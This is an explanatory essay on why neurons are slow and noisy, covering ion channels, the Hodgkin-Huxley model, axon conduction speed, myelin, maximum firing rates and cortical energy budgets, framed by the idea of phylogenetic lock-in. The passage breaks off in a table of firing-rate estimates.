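# Phylogenetic lock-in of the neuron: speed, firing rates and noise

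## How neurons signal, and what it means to inherit a limit

Neurons are the cells that carry and process signals in animal nervous systems. They signal by letting ions, which are charged atoms such as sodium and potassium, pass through proteins in the cell membrane. This is slow compared with signalling by electrons in a wire. A single pulse lasts about a millisecond, and even the fastest nerve fibres carry it at only a couple of hundred metres per second. Ionic signalling is also somewhat noisy, because the proteins open and close partly by chance.

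All nervous systems use the same basic machinery, and its main parts are older than nervous systems. Phylogenetic lock-in is one explanation for why animals still have it. On this account, they inherited the machinery from ancestors without brains, later adaptations came to depend on it, and no workable series of small changes could replace it. Judging how much of the slowness and noise this explains requires knowing how long each step of signaling takes.

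### One signal from start to finish

A neuron's membrane is a thin double layer of fat that ions cannot cross by themselves. Pumps in the membrane, powered by ATP (the molecule cells use as fuel), push sodium out of the cell and bring potassium in, so sodium is plentiful outside and potassium inside. Some potassium channels are always open. In a neuron at rest, a little potassium leaks out through them and leaves the inside negative, by about 60 millivolts according to StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference.

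Each of these gradients works like a battery. As an ion flows down its gradient, it builds up a voltage that opposes the flow, and at some voltage the two forces cancel. This is the ion's equilibrium potential, and the Nernst equation gives its size:

$$E = \frac{kT}{q}\,\ln\frac{c_{\text{out}}}{c_{\text{in}}}$$

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, q is the charge of the ion, and the two c's are its concentrations outside and inside the cell. At body temperature, kT/q is about 27 millivolts for sodium and potassium. StatPearls gives equilibrium potentials of +55 millivolts for sodium and −103 for potassium, which correspond to roughly eight times as much sodium outside as inside, and nearly fifty times as much potassium inside as outside. These ions can drive a neuron's membrane voltage only between those two values. Because the equilibrium potential depends on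 the logarithm of the concentration ratio, moving either limit 60 millivolts further out would take a ratio ten times as large.

The signal begins when voltage-gated ion channels open and let ions flow down their electrochemical gradients. Each channel is a protein with a pore and a gate that responds to voltage. A typical open channel passes millions of ions per second (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025, *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*), or thousands per millisecond.

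When input from other cells makes the inside of the neuron slightly less negative, charged segments of the sodium channels shift outward through the membrane and open the channels' gates. Sodium flows in and makes the inside less negative still, which opens more sodium channels. Past a threshold, this feedback sustains itself, and the voltage rises quickly from about −60 to about +40 millivolts, close to the level at which sodium would stop flowing in even with the channels open. This swing of about 100 millivolts is the action potential, or spike.

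Two processes bring the voltage back down. After about a millisecond, a segment of each sodium channel swings into the open pore and plugs it. Unlike a closed channel, this inactivated channel cannot open in response to a further rise in voltage until the membrane has returned to rest and the plug has come out. Meanwhile, voltage-gated potassium channels, which respond to the same rise in voltage with a slight delay, open and let potassium out. The voltage falls slightly below its resting level and then returns to it. The whole cycle takes 1 to 2 milliseconds, and a typical neuron can repeat it hundreds of times a second, according to Macmillan's *Sequential Opening and Closing of Voltage-Gated Na+ and K+ Channels*. After each spike there is a refractory period, in which the neuron at first cannot fire at all and then fires only in response to stronger input.

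Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out most of this on the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre wide enough to hold electrodes. They held the voltage fixed and measured the current across the membrane, which ran first inward and then outward. When they replaced the sodium outside with choline, an ion that could not get through, the inward current disappeared and the outward current stayed. The inward current therefore had to be sodium, and the outward current was presumably potassium. Their 1952 model treats the membrane as if charged particles had to move into place before ions could pass. Sodium can pass when three particles are in place and a separate blocking particle is out of the way, while potassium can pass when four particles are in place. In the model, m is the chance that a given sodium particle is in place, h is the chance that the blocking particle is out of the way, and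 n is the chance that a given potassium particle is in place. The flow of sodium then depends on m³h and the flow of potassium on n⁴, and m, h and n each take time to adjust to a change in voltage.

Hodgkin and Huxley did not commit to a view of what the particles were, and Catacuzzeno and colleagues point out that the two never mentioned ion channels in their papers. Later work identified the moving charges as parts of proteins. The millisecond in a spike is therefore largely the time proteins take to change shape.

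The spike travels along the axon, the thin fibre that connects a neuron to other cells. The thinnest axons are about a tenth of a micrometre across, and the squid's giant axon is thousands of times wider. Sodium that enters at one patch of membrane drives current along the inside of the fibre and pushes the next patch over its threshold. Hodgkin compared this to a burning fuse of gunpowder, as Drukarch and Wilhelmus (2023) recall in *Thinking about the action potential*. The fibre supplies energy all along its length, so the spike is as large at the far end as it was at the start. The drawback is that the channels in every stretch of bare membrane have to open and close in turn. Myelin partly remedies this in many axons. Its layers of membrane insulate the fibre and leave only short gaps where channels renew the spike.

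A spike is all-or-nothing, so a stronger stimulus produces more spikes rather than bigger ones, and the information arrives piece by piece. The University of Hawaii's *Evolution of pre-myelinate rapid conduction* (2015) describes this as a disadvantage compared with the graded voltages that some other cells use. The light receptors in our eyes, for example, signal with graded voltages instead of spikes, but this works only over short distances.

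The axon ends at a synapse, the junction with the next cell. At most synapses, the arriving spike triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the next cell. At the rest, current passes directly from cell to cell. An average neuron forms about a thousand synapses. If the combined input to the next cell is large enough, that cell fires its own spike.

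The pumps play no direct part in this process after the first step. One spike moves so few of the ions in and around the cell that the gradients hardly change. But the pumps must eventually return those ions, which uses ATP after the spike is over.

### Lock-in and the local optimum

Evolution works by small changes, each of which must leave an animal that can compete with its relatives. According to the University of Hawaii page, species with bare axons had to evolve myelinated ones without losing function on the way, and each novelty a lineage acquired committed it to its own path.

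A process like this can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse, although some large change would make it better. The usual picture is a walker in fog who only ever steps uphill and so gets stuck on top of some hill, quite possibly a low one. In phylogenetic lock-in, small changes also do harm because other parts of the organism have come to rely on the existing design.

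The genetic code is the textbook case of lock-in outside the nervous system. Cells use this table to translate three-letter genetic "words", called codons, into the amino acids that make up proteins, and nearly all life uses the same one. Francis Crick suggested that the code froze because, once many proteins depended on it, changing the meaning of any codon would have altered a great many of them at once. Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026), in *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, cite two kinds of evidence for this. Organisms engineered to use altered codes survive but are measurably less fit. Most of the natural exceptions change only codons that mean "stop", which leaves existing proteins almost untouched.

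Seo and colleagues tested how good the genetic code is by comparing it with every code that differs by a single reassignment. They scored each code for resistance to errors and for its match to the amino acids that cells need, and concluded that the real code is a local optimum. *Evolution of the genetic code*, an earlier modelling study, looked at resistance to errors and placed the code only about halfway up a "rather mediocre" peak, with a huge number of taller ones elsewhere. The two studies used different measures, so they need not conflict. Lock-in hardly depends on which is nearer the truth, because a change that damages thousands of proteins leaves the organism worse off even if the new code is better in itself. A design can therefore become locked in halfway up a peak as easily as at the top, so the survival of an old part is weak evidence that it is good.

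### Hard limits and cost limits

Inheritance is only one possible reason for a slow part. Another is that speed is expensive.

A hard limit is one that no design in the given material can pass, whereas a resource limit can be passed, but only by using more energy or space than the gain is worth. Axon width is an example of a resource limit. Wider axons conduct faster because they have lower internal resistance, but a body has limited room for them. Plugged sodium channels set a hard limit, because a neuron cannot fire again until they unplug, however much ATP it has.

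That is a hard limit for a given channel, but channels differ. Bacterial sodium channels open much more slowly than those of animals when researchers put both into mammalian cells. Jellyfish axons conduct slowly for their width, and the University of Hawaii page attributes this partly to slow channels inherited from single-celled ancestors. So the speed of one sort of channel does not establish what proteins in general can do. A limit is hard only for a particular material, and lock-in, if it is real, keeps neurons from changing that material.

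It is difficult to tell an inherited limit from one imposed by a trade-off, even for a single, much-studied enzyme. Rubisco, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon dioxide, processes a median of about 7 molecules a second, compared with 20 to 80 for other central enzymes. In *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life*, de Pins, Malbranke and colleagues (2025) measured hundreds of natural variants and found none that processed much more than 30. The relatively fast ones mostly belong to organisms that live with little oxygen or that concentrate carbon dioxide around the enzyme. They take this as support for a trade-off in which a faster rubisco binds carbon dioxide less tightly. Bouvier, Emms and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion in *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off*. All rubiscos descend from one ancestral gene, so related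 species can have similar rubiscos because of shared ancestry rather than trade-offs. After correcting for this, they found that the trade-offs were weaker than they had appeared, and that ancestry had limited the enzyme more than all the trade-offs combined.

The correction weakens the case for trade-offs, but it does not explain away a ceiling that hundreds of variants share. The correction applies at least as strongly to neurons. Every animal brain runs on ion channels, but because all animals are related, this is not the result of many independent trials that each favored ion channels.

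The kind of limit that makes a brain slow affects what we can infer from its slowness. If neurons fire slowly because spikes use a lot of energy, then faster firing was not worth the extra food to those animals. That is evidence about the value of speed, at least for a creature that has to find its own meals, but it may not apply to a system with power to spare. If neurons fire slowly because their proteins cannot go faster, we can infer nothing about the value of speed, and faster firing might have helped the animals a great deal.

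People disagree about which of these situations we are in. Some think slow biological parts limit human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, has claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million) short of the thermodynamic limits on efficiency. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* grants that brains are about a million times slower than digital computers but argues that this slowness is probably efficient for the energy available. Energy use rises in proportion to the rate of switching, so by Cannell's estimate a machine equivalent to the brain that needed 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second would need some 10 kilowatts at a million. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply that also discusses Yudkowsky's claim, disputes the thermodynamic analysis behind Cannell's argument.

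Cannell's numbers, if right, show that a fast brain would use a lot of energy, but not that energy use is what kept brains slow. A neuron could not fire a million times a second however much energy it had, because its channels take a good part of a millisecond to open and shut. The two camps may also disagree less than they seem to. Neurons could be close to the best that ions and proteins offer for the energy and still be far behind what some other material would allow, as we would expect of a lineage at a local optimum.

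## Conduction speed: why nerve signals travel at metres per second

A spike travels far more slowly along an axon than an electrical signal does along a wire, because it takes time to move enough charge to the next stretch of membrane to make it fire. The electric field itself adds little delay, since fields spread through a cell almost at once.

The membrane acts as a capacitor, storing charge on either side of an insulating film of fat a few nanometres thick. Current from the firing patch has to charge the next patch before the sodium channels there open.

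The resistance of the fluid inside the axon limits the current, and the capacitance of the membrane determines how much charge it takes to raise the voltage. Hartline and Colman (2007), in *Rapid Conduction and the Evolution of Giant Axons and Myelinated Fibers*, explain that the charging time is proportional to the product of the two, so halving either one halves the time.

Cells have both high internal resistance and high capacitance. The fluid inside a squid's giant axon has a resistivity of about 35 ohm-centimetres, some twenty million times that of copper. According to the University of Hawaii page, the resistivity is about three times higher in vertebrates because their body fluids are less salty. The cell membrane is so thin that its capacitance is about one microfarad per square centimetre.

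### Why wider axons are faster

A rough calculation shows how speed depends on width. Take a bare axon of diameter d, whose interior has resistivity R and whose membrane has capacitance C per unit area. A stretch of length L has an interior resistance of 4RL/πd² and a membrane capacitance of πdLC. Multiplying them gives the time needed to charge the stretch:

$$t = \frac{4RC\,L^2}{d}$$

The length appears squared because a longer stretch has both more resistance and more membrane to charge. Now suppose that the sodium channels take a roughly fixed time τ to open and deliver their current. The spike advances by whatever length it can charge in that time, so setting t equal to τ and dividing L by τ gives the speed:

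$$v \approx \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{RC\,\tau}}$$

Speed therefore rises with the square root of the axon's diameter. An axon four times as wide has a sixteenth of the internal resistance but four times as much membrane to charge. A given stretch charges in a quarter of the time, and the spike travels twice as fast.

This leaves out most of how channels behave, but Andrew Huxley's full analysis in 1959 gave the same square root, multiplied by a factor that depends mainly on how densely channels fill the membrane. For a squid axon 476 micrometres wide and a τ of 0.1 milliseconds, the rough version predicts about 18 metres per second, reasonably close to the 21.2 metres per second measured at 18.5 °C (Crotty, Sangrey and Levy, 2006, *Metabolic Energy Cost of Action Potential Velocity*).

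Channels that worked ten times as fast would make the spike travel only about three times as fast, because τ is also under the square root.

The square-root law fits large invertebrate axons best. *An Optimized Structure-Function Design Principle Underlies Efficient Signaling Dynamics in Neurons* cites measurements on very fine, bare vertebrate axons, where speed rose in proportion to diameter instead.

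Wider axons probably evolve easily, since animals already have ways of growing axons to different widths. Many species have giant axons, several times wider than the other large axons in the same animal. These usually drive escape responses, such as the squid's jet, the crayfish's tail flip and the startle reactions of insects. Even fruit flies have them, although impulses in a fly travel only very short distances.

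However, widening axons is a poor way to limit signal delays in large bodies. If an animal doubled in every dimension, its axons would be twice as long but only about 1.4 times as fast, so signals would take about 40 per cent longer to arrive. To keep the delay constant, a bare axon's diameter has to increase with the square of its length. Crickets' axons widen this way as the animals grow, but according to the University of Hawaii page, a vertebrate whose axons did the same would have an unmanageably large head.

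### Why more sodium channels stop helping

An axon could also charge the next patch sooner by packing more sodium channels into its membrane to let in more current. Alan Hodgkin argued in 1975 that this works only up to a point. Moving the charged segments that open a sodium channel uses up some of the charge that would otherwise raise the voltage, so closed channels act as extra capacitance. Each new channel supplies more current once open but makes its patch slower to reach threshold, and at high enough densities the added capacitance outweighs the added current.

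Hodgkin then proposed that evolution had settled on the channel density that gives the fastest spike. This part has not held up. Crotty and colleagues report that the optimum is twice the squid's real density in a simple model, and more than four times in a model that tracks the moving charges more closely. The squid loses little speed by having fewer channels, though. In Huxley's analysis, which ignores the moving charges, the best density is 6.5 times the squid's and would make the spike only 16 per cent faster.

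Crotty and colleagues suggest that the squid's channel density saves energy instead. They simulated axons that all conducted at 21.2 metres per second, some narrow with many channels and others wide with few. The current that produces the rising part of the spike used the least energy at a density and width fairly close to the real ones. But that current accounts for only a third of the energy. The rest is used by sodium and potassium flows that overlap and cancel out. Total energy use had no minimum and rose with the number of channels, and the axon that was optimal for the rising current used slightly more energy overall than the standard one. So the close match is weak evidence that evolution minimised energy use. The simulations better support the narrower claim that the squid's channel density is well below the fastest one, and that reaching it would take many more channels for very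 little extra speed.

### What myelin changes

Myelin reduces the axon's capacitance. Its layers of membrane act like capacitors in series, so a hundred layers store about a hundredth of the charge that one layer would at the same voltage. Charging the wrapped stretch therefore takes little current, and most of the current flows on to the next gap in the sheath.

The physiologist Ralph Lillie found the principle in 1925 using an iron wire in nitric acid, along which a chemical disturbance travels much as a spike does along a nerve. When he threaded short pieces of glass tubing onto the wire, the disturbance jumped from gap to gap and travelled faster.

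Myelin also changes how speed depends on width. Wider axons have thicker sheaths, and the inner diameter stays at about 0.7 of the outer diameter, according to the Pacific Biosciences Research Center's *Myelin*. If a myelinated axon doubles in width, its circumference doubles, but so does the number of layers, so the capacitance of each millimetre stays the same. The interior resistance still falls to a quarter. In the calculation above, the charging time then falls with the square of the diameter, so speed rises in proportion to the diameter. This also requires the gaps to be further apart in wider axons, as they are.

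Hartline and Colman estimate that myelin makes conduction at least ten times faster in axons more than a few micrometres wide. It also cuts the energy needed for each spike several hundredfold, because far less sodium enters the axon and has to be pumped out.

Myelin's speed advantage shrinks in thin axons. William Rushton calculated that below a diameter of about 1 micrometre, a bare axon would be faster than a myelinated one, as *Synaptic connections formed by patchy projections of pyramidal cells* recounts. Yet most myelinated axons in human white matter, the nerve fibres beneath the brain's surface, are thinner than that. Either Rushton's threshold is too high for the brain, or myelin is useful there because it saves energy.

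### Crossing 15 centimetres

Long fibres in the human brain reach about 15 centimetres, according to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* (Liewald, Miller and colleagues, 2014). In the fibre models in *Simulation insights on the compound action potential in multifascicular nerves*, signals travel at about 4.3 metres per second for each micrometre of diameter in myelinated axons, and at about 0.47 metres per second in an unmyelinated axon 1 micrometre wide. The table applies these figures to an axon 15 centimetres long and 1 micrometre wide.

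| | Bare | Myelinated |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.47 m/s | 4.3 m/s |
| Time to cross 15 cm | about 320 ms | about 35 ms |
| Diameter needed to double the speed | 4 µm | 2 µm |
| Increase in cross-section needed to double the speed | 16-fold | 4-fold |

A delay of a third of a second is longer than most people take to see a light and press a button, so a brain that relied on thin bare axons for its long connections would be noticeably slow. *Spike-Conducting Integrate-and-Fire Model* gives a slightly lower speed for the bare axon, 0.42 metres per second, which would increase the delay to about 360 milliseconds.

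A bare axon cannot practically match the myelinated one's speed through width alone. By the square-root law, it would have to be about 84 micrometres wide, with some 7,000 times the cross-sectional area of the myelinated axon. The Pacific Biosciences Research Center's *Myelin Advantages* estimates that a brain with only bare axons would need to be more than a hundred times larger in each dimension to keep the present travel time between its two halves.

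### Myelin evolved more than once

Myelin seems to have evolved independently four times, once in vertebrates, once in annelid worms and twice in crustaceans. These groups are only distantly related and build their sheaths differently. In vertebrates, one sheet of membrane spirals around the axon, while in shrimp each layer forms a separate ring that closes in a seam. Vertebrate sheaths have gaps that run all the way around the fibre, but the sheaths of earthworms and some shrimp have small holes instead. Lampreys, hagfish, insects and molluscs have no myelin, so the squid, a mollusc, has to rely on wide axons for speed.

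Such a sheath might not be able to evolve by small improvements. Young, Castelfranco and Hartline, in *The “Lillie Transition”*, simulated an axon 10 micrometres wide inside a loose sheath and gradually tightened the sheath. At first the spike slowed from 1.73 to 1.60 metres per second, because current returning outside the axon had to flow through a narrower space. Then it sped up, reaching 9.4 metres per second when the gap had narrowed to a nanometre. The initial slowdown was 8 per cent at 6.3 °C and nearly 20 per cent at 15 °C.

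An animal that began with a loose sheath would thus have had slower axons before faster ones. Myelin may instead have begun in a form that sped up conduction from the start. Hartline and Colman cite a prediction that a single layer of membrane, sealed in random patches over half of the axon's surface, would speed up conduction by about 20 per cent. They stress that this is speculative, since nobody has found a living animal with half-formed myelin.

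Still, if four lineages evolved a sheath, the obstacles cannot have been very great. Lock-in matters less here than for the genetic code, because a sheath goes around the outside of the axon, and the channels, pumps and synapses can keep working much as before.

### The shrimp's record

The fastest known axons belong to penaeid shrimp. Hartline and Colman report that shrimp fibres 120 micrometres wide conduct at over 200 metres per second, compared with about 100 for the fastest vertebrate axons they know of. The gap may be smaller, because BioNumbers' *Impulse conduction velocity, fastest known in the invertebrate (and vertebrate) system* notes a figure of 164 metres per second for a tract in the cat.

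In the shrimp's fibre, an axon only about 10 micrometres wide lies inside a much wider tube of myelin, with fluid filling the space between them. Current that enters the axon soon leaks out through its thin membrane, as it would in a bare axon, but the myelin keeps it inside the tube. The current therefore flows along the tube through its full width, and meets resistance as low as in a giant axon of the same width.

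The fluid also conducts electricity almost as well as sea water. Its resistivity is 23 ohm-centimetres, compared with the squid axon's 35, and this difference should add about 25 per cent to the speed. The shrimp's sodium channels are unusually fast too. At about 20 °C, their current can peak in 0.1 milliseconds, compared with nearly 0.2 in a rabbit.

The shrimp's fibre is not especially fast for its width, though. Liewald and colleagues cite a speed of about 50 metres per second for cat nerve fibres 10 micrometres in diameter. If speed stayed proportional to width, a cat fibre as wide as the shrimp's would conduct at about 600 metres per second, although the comparison favours the cat because its nerves are much warmer. Ions and proteins therefore probably allow speeds above 200 metres per second, the fastest conduction known in any animal.

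### Speeds inside brains

The textbook figure of 100 metres per second describes the fastest fibres in the body. Signals within the brain are usually much slower.

The best human measurements come from people with epilepsy whose surgeons had placed electrode grids on the surface of their brains. In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings from 74 such patients aged 4 to 51. Clinicians had sent ten brief pulses, five seconds apart, through one pair of electrodes and recorded the response at the others. The researchers timed the first dip in voltage at each responding electrode. To calculate speed, they divided the length of the fibre tract between the two sites by this delay.

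Signals in the long tracts travelled at roughly 1.5 to 3 metres per second in children aged 6 to 13 and at 3 to 6 metres per second in adults. On the longest tracts, the delay fell from around 50 milliseconds in childhood to between 20 and 30 milliseconds in adulthood, and it kept falling until at least age 30. The short fibres that link neighbouring folds of the brain were slower, with top speeds of about 2 to 3 metres per second.

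These figures somewhat understate the speed of the axons. The dip in voltage probably comes from synapses in the receiving area, so the delay includes the time the signal takes to cross them and the time the response takes to peak. Van Blooijs and colleagues also had to ignore the first 9 milliseconds, when the pulse itself disturbs the recording, and a signal in one of the brain's fastest fibres might have arrived by then.

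But anatomy suggests that the measured speeds are about right for most axons. Liewald and colleagues used electron microscopes to measure myelinated axons from three donated human brains. The diameters ranged from 0.16 to 9 micrometres, and most of the averages were below 1 micrometre. In the superior longitudinal fascicle, one of the tracts where van Blooijs and colleagues timed signals, the average was about 0.7 micrometres in most samples. At 4 or 5 metres per second per micrometre, an axon of that size would conduct at around 3 metres per second, which is at the lower end of the adult range.

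Liewald and colleagues found the 9-micrometre axon by searching for the largest one they could, and no axon in their random samples was wider than about 5 micrometres. Fibres like it could carry a signal 15 centimetres in around 5 milliseconds, at 30 metres per second. Larger brains seem to have a few of these fast fibres, while most of their axons remain thin. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, the average width of white matter axons increases only slightly as brains get larger, and the thickest 5 per cent account for most of that increase.

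Liewald and colleagues suggest that slow axons may be useful. If signals take different times to reach a neuron, the neuron can respond to a pattern spread out in time, such as the one that distinguishes the sound "b" from "p". That is possible, but it does not show that brains have slow axons for this purpose, because thin axons would be slow whether or not the delays helped.

In grey matter, where most of the brain's local connections are, axons are thinner still. They are about 0.2 to 0.3 micrometres wide and mostly bare. Axons much thinner than this would fire by accident, because their channels open at random. At this size, structures inside the axon also slow the signal. In the simulations of *Mitochondria delay action potential propagation*, a mitochondrion (which supplies the cell with ATP) slowed the spike by 36 per cent along the stretch it occupied in a 0.2-micrometre axon. Estimates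 of how fast signals spread sideways through the cat's visual cortex range from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second.

Piña Novo, Gao and colleagues (2025) found a similarly low speed in mice in *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*. They flashed a light for 5 milliseconds on the paws of mice with light-sensitive nerves there, and recorded spikes in the cortical areas that handle touch and control movement. The touch area responded after about 15 milliseconds, and the movement area, less than a millimetre away, responded about 10 milliseconds later. The signal travelled from paw to cortex at about 3 metres per second, but between the two cortical areas at only about 0.14 metres per second.

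The lower figure understates the speed of a spike, because the route between the areas passes through several neurons, and at each one the signal has to cross a synapse and bring the next cell to threshold. The straight line between the electrodes is also shorter than the path along the axons. Piña Novo and colleagues put the speed of thin bare axons in the cortex at about 0.2 metres per second. At that speed, the 0.92 millimetres between the electrodes would take less than 5 milliseconds, or about half the delay. Synapses and the neurons' response times could easily account for the rest.

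### What more space would buy

Signals in the brain usually travel at a few metres per second, compared with 100 in the body, mostly because faster axons take up more space. The brain has a few faster axons but no room for many. Widening the average axon in a long tract from 0.7 to 9 micrometres would make it about 13 times as fast but increase its cross-section about 165 times. White matter already makes up over 40 per cent of the volume of the human neocortex, compared with 6 per cent in a hedgehog. A brain with so many wide axons would also have to be larger, so signals would have farther to travel, which would offset part of the gain in speed.

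Every axon's materials set a hard limit on its conduction speed, because current has to flow through salty water and charge a thin film of fat, and proteins have to change shape. The penaeid shrimp shows that the fluid and the channels can be improved somewhat, but speed rises only with the square root of each. If a vertebrate's axons held fluid as conductive as the shrimp's, its spikes would travel about twice as fast.

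The only remaining ways to speed up an axon's signals are to widen the axon and insulate it, and these cannot make it as fast as a metal cable. Signals in a copper cable travel at around 200 million metres per second. A myelinated axon gains 5 metres per second for every micrometre of width, so it would have to be 40 metres wide to match that speed.

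## Firing rates: the maximum a neuron can reach and the average it can afford

Some neurons can fire more than a thousand spikes a second in short bursts, yet the average neuron in the human cortex probably fires less than once a second. Ion channels set the maximum, while the average seems to depend largely on energy, although the role of energy is harder to establish.

### Why a neuron has to wait

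The refractory period has two parts. During the absolute refractory period, so few sodium channels have recovered from inactivation that no input can start another spike. During the relative refractory period that follows, enough channels have recovered, but the input has to be stronger than usual because potassium is still flowing out of the cell.

Suppose that a spike plugs every sodium channel, and that once the voltage has fallen, the channels recover with a time constant τ. The fraction that is ready after a further time t is

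$$f = 1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

Half the channels are ready after about 0.7τ, and 86 per cent after 2τ. If the voltage takes half a millisecond to rise and fall, τ is 0.7 milliseconds, and the neuron needs half its channels to fire again, then it can fire about once every millisecond. These numbers are illustrative, but a refractory period of around a millisecond is typical, which limits firing to around 1,000 spikes a second. Spikes also get weaker as a neuron approaches this limit, because fewer channels take part in each one.

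Fast-firing neurons shorten the cycle with a family of potassium channels called Kv3. These channels open only at voltages reached during a spike, and they open and close quickly. They therefore bring the voltage down early, which lets the sodium channels start recovering, and then close before they can delay the next spike.

*Human Nav1.6 Channels Generate Larger Resurgent Currents than Human Nav1.1 Channels* lists three properties of sodium channels that probably also help a cell fire fast: the channels recover rapidly after a spike, some never become plugged during it, and few become plugged while the voltage climbs towards the next one.

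### A thousand spikes a second in the cerebellum

Some of the highest firing rates on record come from mossy fibres, the axons that carry signals into the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to time movements. In living animals, they fire at up to 1,200 spikes a second. In *Ultrafast action potentials mediate kilohertz signaling at a central synapse*, Ritzau Jost, Delvendahl and colleagues (2014) used slices of mouse brain at body temperature to investigate how the fibres fire so fast. They attached one electrode to a bouton, a swelling where the mossy fibre releases its transmitter, and another to a granule cell that receives its signals.

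Spikes in the mossy fibre boutons averaged about 107 microseconds wide at half their height, across 44 boutons. Every earlier measurement had been at least twice that. A toxin that slows Kv3 channels widened the spikes to about 200 microseconds, and one that blocks a related family, Kv1, widened them to about 265. When a drug blocked both families, the spikes lasted about a millisecond. In several other fast cells, mainly Kv3 channels keep the spikes short, but mossy fibres need both families.

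To find the maximum firing rate, the researchers stimulated the axons with trains of 11 pulses at increasing rates. Delvendahl (2017) gives the results for ten boutons in *Mechanismen der synaptischen Übertragung an der zerebellären Moosfaser-Körnerzell-Synapse*, a thesis that reprints the paper. On average, the boutons could fire 1,000 times a second without missing a pulse, and some kept up at around 1,500. Boutons with narrower spikes tended to reach higher rates. Just below each bouton's maximum rate, the last spike of the train was only 11 per cent wider and 5 per cent smaller than the first, so most of the sodium channels must have recovered in about a millisecond.

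In a separate test, the researchers checked whether the signal also crosses the synapse at this rate. They imposed 20 spike-like voltage pulses on the bouton, one per millisecond, instead of relying on natural spikes. The granule cell responded throughout the train. In the pair shown in the paper, the bouton released about one packet of transmitter onto the cell every millisecond.

This is good evidence for transmission at 1,000 spikes a second, but only over 20 milliseconds. A bouton had about 20 packets ready for each granule cell and replaced them at roughly 400 a second. At 1,000 spikes a second the ready packets would soon run out, and after that fewer than half the spikes could deliver one.

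Ion channels therefore allow cycles shorter than a millisecond. The mossy fibre uses the same kinds of channel as other neurons, yet its fastest boutons can fire every two-thirds of a millisecond. Evolution has evidently shortened the refractory period by changing the cell's set of channels.

### Fast cells in the cortex and in electric fish

The cortex also has fast-spiking cells, most of which inhibit their neighbours. In *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, Tore, Monni and colleagues (2026) report maximum average rates of 338 spikes a second in humans and 215 in mice. They describe the mouse cells as pyramidal neurons, the excitatory cells that make up most of the cortex. This appears to be a mistake, because the figures come from *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2016).

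Pyramidal neurons are much slower. *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons* describes experiments on slices of cortex from epilepsy patients aged 1 to 21. Researchers stimulated the tissue for 400 milliseconds at a time. The pyramidal neurons kept up with 20 pulses a second, but at 50 or 100 they soon fell behind, while the fast-spiking cells fired throughout. Blocking inhibition from other cells with a drug made the pyramidal neurons fire somewhat faster, but they still could not keep up.

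Some neurons sustain high firing rates throughout an animal's life. The glass knifefish, a weakly electric fish, senses its surroundings with an electric field that it generates in pulses, several hundred times a second, day and night. Pacemaker neurons in its brain trigger every pulse, and the cells of its electric organ (modified muscle cells, in this species) fire in step with them. Each pulse lets a large amount of sodium into those cells, and pumps must use energy to remove it.

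### What a spike costs

After a spike, both the cell that fired and the cells that receive its signal have to pump out sodium, because the spike also opens channels at thousands of synapses, where sodium enters the receiving cells.

In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) added up these flows for rodents. They estimated that spikes use 47 per cent of grey matter's signalling energy, the effects of transmitter on receiving cells 34 per cent, and resting voltages 13 per cent. They predicted that, to save energy, a brain should have no more than 15 per cent of its neurons active at once.

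Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, adapted the budget to the human cortex, where neurons have longer axons and more synapses. By this estimate one spike costs 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, 3.3 times as much as in a rat. Lennie then worked backwards from measurements of how much glucose the cortex uses:

- The cortex produces about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP a minute.
- The pumps that move sodium and potassium use half of that, or 1.7 × 10²¹.
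- Holding neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage takes 1.3 × 10²¹.
- About 3.9 × 10²⁰ remains for pumping after spikes, at 2.2 billion molecules per spike.

Dividing this remainder among 19 billion neurons and 60 seconds gives the average rate:

$$r = \frac{3.9\times10^{20}}{60\times(1.9\times10^{10})\times(2.2\times10^{9})} \approx 0.16 \text{ spikes per second}$$

That is one spike every six seconds.

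The result is sensitive to error because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If maintaining resting voltages took 10 per cent more energy than Lennie assumed, the rate would fall by a third. Lennie writes that no single source of error has a large effect, but the paper's supplement gives reason to doubt this. Published values for the pumps' share of the energy run from 40 to 60 per cent, and at 40 per cent the average rate drops to 0.02 spikes a second. When Lennie changed several assumptions at once to favour more firing, the rate rose to 0.94.

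Later work has lowered the estimate of how much energy spikes use. Both budgets rest on the assumption that four times as much sodium enters during a spike as the voltage change requires, because sodium and potassium currents overlap. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced that figure, which came from the squid, with measurements from mammals. These put the factor at only 1.24 in the pyramidal neurons of the cortex. With this lower factor, spikes use 21 per cent of the signalling energy and receiving cells use half.

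Warmth may explain part of the difference. *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials* reports that the total sodium load on cortical neurons is lowest at about 37 °C, and argues that mammals did not need specially adapted channels to reduce the energy their spikes use.

The correction changes Lennie's result less than one might expect, because synapses use most of the energy that a spike requires. Lowering the energy assigned to the spike itself by 69 per cent, as Howarth and colleagues do, raises the average from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes a second.

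### How many neurons could fire at once

Dividing each of these average rates by 100 gives the fraction of neurons that could fire at 100 spikes a second at the same time if all the others stayed silent.

| Assumptions | Average rate (spikes per second) | Share of neurons that could fire at 100 a second | Number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennie, with pumps using 40% of the energy | 0.02 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 million |
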